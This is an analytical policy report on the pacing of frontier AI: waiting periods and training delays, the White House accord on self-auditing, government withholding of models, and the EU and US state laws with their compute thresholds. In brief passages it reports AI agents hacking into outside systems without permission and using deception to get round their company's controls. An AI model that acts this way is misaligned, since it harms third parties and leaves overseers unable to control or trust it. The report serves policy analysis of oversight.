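Other companies have mostly offered support in principle. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined his call, but endorsing slower progress does not commit a company to any particular speed. Under the White House accord, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer in response to an accident, not under a standing rule.

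### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project ran these measures through its computer model of AI progress. Lifland gives the median delay to two milestones: an AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
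|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Each of these medians comes from a wide range of possible outcomes. The figures for 60 to 90 days also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, while Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

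A six-week delay slows progress so little because it stops only one stage of the work. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models, with help from existing AI models, while more chips arrive. The postponed run then starts with better algorithms and more hardware. Suppose that both double in effectiveness every six months and that the run would have taken 12 weeks. After a six-week delay, it would need just under nine weeks to reach the same result and would finish less than three weeks late. The next model might hardly be late, because most of the research behind it would have continued during the delay.

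Lifland calls this unused progress a "software overhang". It could cause a sudden jump when training resumes, and he warns that rivals can steal it in the meantime. He therefore wants to slow research on algorithms as well as training runs.

A waiting period does more because it slows that research every time a new model appears. Its effect is still limited, since researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock ran the same AI Futures model separately and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Any error in the model would affect both their results and Lifland's, so theirs don't independently confirm his. Amodei hoped in September that pacing would provide "an extra year or two" for alignment research, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide that much time.

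Amodei instead judges the delay by what Anthropic risks commercially, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company could give up much of its lead and delay dangerous AI only slightly, particularly if its rivals carried on. And if the security work done in those six weeks stopped someone from stealing the next model's weights, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date.

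### The race to the top and its critics

Amodei's case for acting alone depends on the race to the top, in which one company adopts a safety practice and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. Publishing safety research also lets rivals use it directly. Amodei says the effect is strongest for the leading company, though it works to some extent for others.

The example of embedded evaluators fits the theory fairly well, since Anthropic's promise came before similar pledges across the industry. But the White House had its own reasons to ask for those pledges, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed. Waiting periods will be a harder test of the theory because they slow a company's research, which outside evaluators don't have to do.

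In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting a company in the race design the rules. He accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first. In September Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public. It proposed that the government require competitors to adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already used. Karpf would prefer public agencies to enforce the law more aggressively and make companies pay for the harm they cause.

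Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because a government sends them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work alongside people earning far more, and might soon apply to join them. Even junior jobs there are advertised at around $400,000. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before it collapsed. He also cites another critic's complaint that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

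Amodei's proposals go beyond self-regulation and address part of this. In September he called for governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November for mandatory testing, official power to block models and continued liability. Anthropic's ban on evaluators holding equity removes one conflict of interest, but not the attraction of a well-paid job. Until a law passes, Anthropic still decides how much access to give and what to redact.

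The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, made a broader attack on Anthropic in a statement on 18 November. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to the statement, the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the pause commitments Anthropic had dropped in February. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, so they are unlikely to have agreed on a remedy.

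Amodei's essay came twelve days later. He admits to many mistakes, but says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The training delay supports the first claim. Outsiders can't easily rely on the second, because he names no evidence that would convince the company to stop, and the February decision removed the commitments that might have bound it.

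Another criticism is that Anthropic's strategy speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by staying at the front, Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices. That might be worthwhile if the best current practices were enough, but Mowshowitz considers them woefully inadequate, and notes that by Amodei's own account a company can raise standards from second place. Amodei grants the point about speed but defends the strategy on balance by comparing the world with one in which Anthropic did not exist, which nobody can observe.

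People who want AI development to stop see pacing it as far too cautious. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people would not forget a technology they badly wanted. She compares worrying now about an overlong halt to a person on fire refusing to be put out for fear of never getting warm again.

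Amodei, who believes safe AI is possible, replies that a halt would let authoritarian states build AI first and would give up great benefits. The first objection is strongest against an American pause without an agreement. Lifland, who wants a pause followed by talks with China, allows for this objection by resuming research if the talks fail. The strength of the second objection depends on how large the risk is and how much of it the extra time would remove.

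## Leaving the pace to companies: the White House accord of September 2026

In the same month that Amodei called for a slowdown, President Donald Trump invited the heads of the largest American AI companies to the White House. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaves each company to check its own work. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord's title does not refer specifically to AI that outperforms human experts.

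### What the companies signed

The signatories, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign. The document is two pages long, including the page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four "layers of controls and audits":

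1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
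4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The clause on hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own.

Auditors under this scheme check whether a company's controls work as intended. They don't have to judge whether the controls are strict enough, so a company could pass by enforcing a lax rule. A safety case would have to show that the system is safe enough to use, which is harder.

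The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show them to the public, the government or its competitors. In the race models, developers hold back more readily when they can see their rivals doing the same, and internal reports do little to show them that. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and they may learn something about each other at those meetings.

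The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. It sets no waiting period and no cap on research compute, so a company can follow all four layers while training new models as fast as its chips allow. Fixing a fault might take time, but the company decides how much time to spend. The accord does at least cover models during training as well as after release.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, though the text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and that his adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start, and one "that the whole industry could come to", according to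 *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026). The text is probably so undemanding because it had to suit both Amodei and companies that worry much less about the risks.

### From the Action Plan to the accord

Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to remove restrictions on AI, and soon revoked President Biden's AI executive order. In July 2025 his administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan presented victory in the AI race as essential to national security and the economy. The plan also told officials to look for burdensome regulations to remove, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An order in December 2025 targeted state AI laws, and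 in March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override those laws without creating a new regulator.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. This gave the Trump administration, which had wanted to stay out of the industry's way, a reason to look at models before their release. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the order's two main parts, one on improving cybersecurity and one on companies voluntarily disclosing "covered frontier models" before release. Under the second part, the government could have access to these models for up to 30 days. Classified tests would determine which models the order covered.

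The order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without a new act of Congress or an existing legal power, and the order cited no such power. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that officials might use early access to win concessions from developers.

### The withdrawal of two models

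On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, explains that Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5 and that the government had banned foreigners from using it. Americans lost access too, probably because a company selling a model online can't easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

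OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch.

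Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees this as licensing in practice. He argues this in Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, and at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A licensing system needs standards, an official who decides whether a company has met them, and a penalty for going ahead without approval. The administration wrote the standards in a framework it reportedly finished in early August and kept secret. It decided when OpenAI could launch GPT-5.6. Every developer knew from what had happened to Anthropic that a refusal might be penalized. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but thinks that together they amount to one.

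People with quite different politics agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The evidence for this is still fairly thin, because it comes from two companies in one month, and nobody knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused. An ordinary licence also comes with published criteria and a right of appeal. In September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to publish the framework, in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). By early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

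Companies still control how fast they develop models, but they no longer fully control when they release them. The government kept Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days and delayed the general launch of GPT-5.6 by 12 days. Neither step capped the training of the next model. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this combination of hands-off principles and case-by-case intervention a "shadow AI policy". The accord added a public promise of self-regulation but did not replace the secret framework.

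### Trump's statements in the autumn

Over the autumn, Trump became more willing to talk about the dangers of AI. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

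But Trump's opposition to binding rules hardly changed. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The accord suits that position because it lets him acknowledge a risk without creating binding rules.

### Who knows enough to decide

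Supporters of private discretion first point to what companies know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that officials lack the scattered, practical information needed to make good economic decisions. Amodei takes this point seriously in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and adds the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

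Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary rules supports this. Amodei writes that when a company gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements, those that matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. A company can rewrite such a list, but Congress might need years to do the same. AEI, a free-market think tank, concludes that practitioners should develop standards from experience, and that a slower and messier process is worth having because it can adapt.

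But a company may know about a danger and not act on it. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The harm from these attacks falls largely on people who have no say in the company's decisions. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn a company $1 billion, with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage to others. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice what the company would earn, so society would be better off if the company waited. But if the company thinks it would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $200 million, and it gains by releasing the model early.

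Defenders of letting companies decide can reply that the company should then pay for all of the damage. With full liability, its average loss would be $2 billion, and it would choose to wait without any official having to understand the model. This is a good answer for harms that courts can trace and companies can afford, but it fails when the damage exceeds what the company is worth, which is the case that most worries supporters of slowing.

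Amodei thinks that the argument from knowledge was right in 2023 and 2024, but that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. He wants qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Some testers could be private organisations, so the state would not need to employ all the experts itself.

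### Competition and its pressures

Competing companies have to offer better models at lower prices, which is how the benefits of AI reach people who will never work on it. AEI warns against copying the European Union, where it says heavy regulation has delayed product launches, discouraged investment and left consumers behind. RANE warned that Trump's own interventions in June could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Even Amodei worries more about regulators slowing progress than about their missing a risk when AI is used in fields such as medicine. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he expects AI to overload that system unless governments reform it.

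The same competition also rewards haste. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading start-ups could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but the contest to build stronger models has driven much of their progress. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hardin's *White House working group on AI* (2026) includes a May statement in which Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that large technology companies "cannot self-regulate".

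Companies' requests for limits are evidence for Aguirre's view. When their leaders called for a slowdown in September, the accompanying proposals relied on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. If each company could choose the right pace on its own, its leaders would have less reason to ask for help.

Altman partly replied at the time by welcoming a federal framework but saying OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. He later said the company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Huang made the commercial case at the White House, saying "safety is how trust is earned".

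The need for trust gives companies a reason to fix faults that customers notice, but less reason to prevent a rare disaster that no customer has seen. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Associated Press that the AI industry should define success the way airlines do, as being on time and going years without a crash. Airlines compete on fares and routes while a regulator sets the safety rules, so regulation need not end competition. But aviation regulators learned much of what they know from decades of accidents, and AI companies replace frontier models every few months.

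### Whether rules protect the leaders

AEI's other objection is that a licensing system could protect established companies from newcomers. If testing a model cost $50 million, the expense would be minor for a company with tens of billions in revenue but would take half the money of a start-up with $100 million in the bank. On this view, when the largest companies ask for regulation, they may be asking for protection from competition. Karpf makes a similar complaint about Anthropic.

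A high compute threshold would avoid much of this problem. Amodei's proposed tests would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and a start-up that can pay for such a training run can probably pay for the tests. AEI could fairly answer that thresholds become outdated. As chips and methods improve, later models might cause as much harm with less compute, and legislators would have to choose between leaving those models untested and lowering the threshold until it covered small companies.

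An informal approach doesn't necessarily help newcomers either. Under the accord, six large companies will meet to write standards that others may later have to follow. The government's informal system also favours companies with good contacts in Washington. With a formal rule, even a burdensome one, a small company at least knows what it has to do. By the end of June, some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

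### The danger of state control

The events of June best support the argument about government power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government able to block a model's release can keep the developer from earning revenue, and so can demand something in return for allowing the release. The first demands might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what models say, as the Chinese government already does.

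Conner, who wants more regulation, describes similar abuses, all hypothetical. Under a secret system, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to the best models before an election and refuse the other. It could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. But when the government restricted Anthropic's models, the two were already in a legal fight over the Department of Defense's attempt, begun in February, to designate the company a "supply chain risk". One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the "worst version" of licensing, and suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic more than it feared the model. Conner allows that the restriction may have been legitimate.

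Private control concentrates power too. Amodei points to the East India Company and the American corporations of the Gilded Age, some of which captured governments or began to act like them. He doubts that it is safe to entrust AI entirely to either companies or governments. Because there was no licensing law, government officials were able to act in June without published criteria. Someone who fears arbitrary power therefore has a reason to want a statute that defines and limits what officials may do. Amodei would let the government block a model only because of the four dangers he names, and would add protections against political favouritism. Conner wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

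Those safeguards might work too slowly. The government held up the general launch of GPT-5.6 for 12 days, and a court would rarely reach a final decision that quickly. A company that will need approval for its next model may also prefer not to sue. A statute would make abuse easier to see and to punish afterwards, but a hostile administration could still do considerable damage through delay. That is a strong reason to keep the grounds for blocking a model narrow and to have people outside the White House run the tests.

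### Whether the companies are complying

Ten weeks after the signing, there is little public evidence about whether the companies are keeping their promises, and the accord doesn't require them to provide any.

Anthropic has done the most in public. METR's access to the company partly fits the third layer, but Anthropic had promised it before the accord, and METR's report was about how fast AI is accelerating the company's research. A third-layer audit would test whether the company's controls work. OpenAI had also said before the accord that it would follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators.

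Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies tell them about their internal teams and board committees. The simplest useful evidence would be a published list of each company's auditor, the date of its last assessment and the number of unresolved problems, none of which would have to reveal a trade secret.

### The next Congress

In the November 2026 elections the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that AI will be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Without any new law, a committee with subpoena power could demand the secret framework and the companies' audit reports. That would be the first real test of the accord by anyone outside the companies.

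Legislation is harder because Trump would have to sign it, or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) still judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before. It found that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring safety did well.

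Members of the outgoing Congress have already introduced several bills. Tech Policy Press describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Any bill that hasn't passed by the end of the session lapses, so supporters would have to reintroduce it in January.

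A law requiring audits might be the easiest for Trump to accept, since the accord he signed promises audits and anticipates making them law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the administration was considering such a law. But putting the four layers into law would still let companies set their own pace. A limit on that pace would need separate provisions, and Trump has given no sign that he would sign one that bound only American companies.

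## Laws meant to keep up with the technology: Europe, California, New York and Illinois

While the White House relied on promises, the European Union and three American states passed binding laws on frontier AI. Their legislators had to write rules for models that nobody had built yet. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, the British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change a technology's course only early on, before it knows which effects to prevent. A legislator in 2023 might have written careful rules about chatbots that give bad advice but overlooked agents that break into other companies' computers.

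Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The European law follows this advice by letting officials revise some of the rules. The American states mostly chose to collect information first and leave any limits for later. Amodei defends that choice for the period when the risks were still unclear. He argues that legislators could use companies' disclosures about their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents to write narrower and better laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes the California law as a way to build evidence without freezing the technology.

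### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. It places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as a biological attack or a loss of human control.

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion additions and multiplications. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate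 a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires developers to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce any systemic risks they find. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware from attack. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Otherwise it has to show that its own methods are adequate, so a company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the law.

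These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until the Commission's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The office can demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask a company to withdraw a model from the market. Models on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

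A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus did not change those dates, but it postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the rules were delayed because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

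### Three state laws

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition. The three differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and audits.

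| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
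| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

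In its framework, a company explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it secures its model weights. The framework must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company. Large developers normally send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of those risks every three months. The laws therefore apply to part of the period before a model is released.

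The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. On a plain reading, a company whose weights are stolen has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. Companies must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", but only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face did no harm on that scale. Under these definitions, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met three conditions, each of which lawyers could dispute: OpenAI's agents used deception to get around the company's controls, they did so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and the way they did it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

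### Which parts can change

| Law | What officials, companies or auditors can change | What needs new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The compute threshold, the criteria for designating a model, the code of practice | The basic duties and the maximum fines |
| California | Each company's framework | The compute and revenue thresholds, incident definitions, deadlines and penalties |
| New York | Each company's framework, and additional reporting or publication rules | Same as California |
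| Illinois | Each company's framework, and the auditor's methods | Same as California, plus the duty to hire an auditor |

Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York gave more power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write rules without waiting for legislators.

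The companies' own frameworks are the most adaptable part of the state laws, and also the easiest to weaken. A company that makes a material change to its framework, even one that makes it less strict, only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and nothing in SB 53 forbids such a change. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill a senator introduced in May, would set minimum standards for frameworks.

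Illinois partly fills this gap with audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor sees unredacted documents, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But as with the White House accord, the auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed the rules, including those it wrote for itself. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement Karpf distrusts.

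Europe can change its threshold more easily, but has so far kept it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the threshold updated, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were about to pass the threshold of 10^25. The Act's consolidated text of 27 July still uses that figure.

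It isn't clear whether the compute threshold should go up or down. As chips get cheaper, more companies cross a fixed threshold, including some whose models are far behind the best. Raising it would let the AI Office concentrate on the most capable models. But algorithms also improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in three years, and a higher threshold would miss it. No single number can account for both trends, which is a good reason for Europe to let officials designate individual models.

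### A model below the threshold

Extra computation after release causes a related problem. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion weights on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so the total is about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold.

Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of breaking into a particular network in one attempt of a million tokens. Someone who runs 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300), and will know when an attempt works. The 300 attempts together take 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the training compute. Repeated attempts can therefore make a model that fails 99% of the time useful to an attacker, without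 changing its weights or its training total of 7.8 × 10^24 operations.

The European presumption never applies to this model. The Commission could still designate it, because the criteria in the European Commission's *Recital 111* include a model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use. The developer would also have to notify the Commission if the model's capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. But somebody has to discover the capability, and a tester who allows the model only one attempt will probably miss it.

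The result changes if the company uses the extra computation for training. Suppose it has the model write many long solutions and trains on the best ones before release. Recital 111 counts both the writing and the training. If together they take another 3 × 10^24 operations, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

The state laws work similarly, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not ordinary use, though their threshold is ten times Europe's. The states have no way to designate a model for its capabilities, so a model under 10^26 operations is outside all three laws, however dangerous it proves to be. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

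### Whether these laws slow anything down

None of the four laws sets a waiting period or caps research compute. In the three states, a company can publish its report on a new model when it releases the model. New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, but this works as a registration that mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and nobody has to approve the model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

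Only the European Act lets a regulator hold a model back, and that power mainly covers the model's availability on the European market. A company that withdrew a model from Europe could keep using it in California to build the next one. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, so the Act may not apply at all to a model that never leaves the laboratory.

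The laws could still slow companies indirectly. A company that promises in its framework to run certain tests before release has to run them, and California can fine it for breaking its own rules. But the highest fine in any of the three states is $3 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every half hour. The European maximum for a company of that size is 3% of annual revenue, or $1.5 billion, which is large enough to affect a decision about a release.

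Published frameworks let companies in a race see what precautions their rivals have promised. If each company is willing to hold back as long as the others do (an assurance game), this makes restraint easier. Incident reports help less, because all three states keep them confidential and publish only anonymised totals.

### How far one place's rules reach

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI in the EU, so San Francisco companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have to comply. California, New York and Illinois have a similar influence over the rest of the United States. Dougherty (2026) reports that legislators put the three states' combined share of the American AI market at roughly 40%. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states have created "essentially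 a national framework".

How far a rule's effects spread beyond the place that passed it depends on what the rule requires. A company writes one framework and publishes it to everyone. If it changes how it trains a model to comply with EU law, customers in Texas and India probably get the same model, because training a separate one is expensive. Restrictions on release spread much less, since a company can easily block its online service in one country or launch it there later. A laboratory that neither works nor sells in these places has no duty to comply, which matters most for Chinese companies that serve mainly their home market.

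Some legislators have tried to make these laws compatible. A separate Illinois bill proposed letting developers meet some of their duties by agreeing to follow the European safety and security rules.

### Compliance and cost

Most of the companies with systemic-risk models have signed the European code and are implementing it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Signing shows what a company intends, but outsiders can't see most of what it does afterward.

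The Commission prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those fail. It has few staff to do more. In July the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission had asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. If 40 models crossed the threshold, the safety team would have about one person for each. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

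Enforcement could also provoke the US government. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A fine on an American AI developer could lead to a trade dispute that costs Europe far more than the fine brings in.

There is even less evidence from the states. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework under SB 53, but not whether its staff follow it. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due by January 2027, and Illinois companies don't need to hire auditors until 2028. Legislators were supposed to use these reports to write better laws, but most of the evidence will arrive after several more generations of models.

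Nobody has published a reliable figure for the cost of compliance. It is probably small for the largest developers, since, according to SB 53, they were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. If a company needed 20 extra people at $400,000 each, it would pay $8 million a year. That is 1.6% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.016% for one with $50 billion. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the system. The delay to Europe's high-risk rules suggests that companies also face uncertainty when a duty takes effect before anyone has explained how to meet it.

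### One national rule or many

SB 53 became law after Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) recounts. Trump's order against state laws and his administration's later request to Congress were further attempts at federal pre-emption. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month as the order.

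People who want one national rule object to the emerging "patchwork" of state laws that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes. From January, a company with a serious incident may have to report it to different agencies in three states, on two different deadlines. If more states add their own definitions, a company could spend more time reporting an incident than fixing its cause. Critics also object that legislators in three states are in effect setting rules for people who can't vote for them, and that only the federal government can combine safety rules with classified intelligence and negotiate with Beijing.

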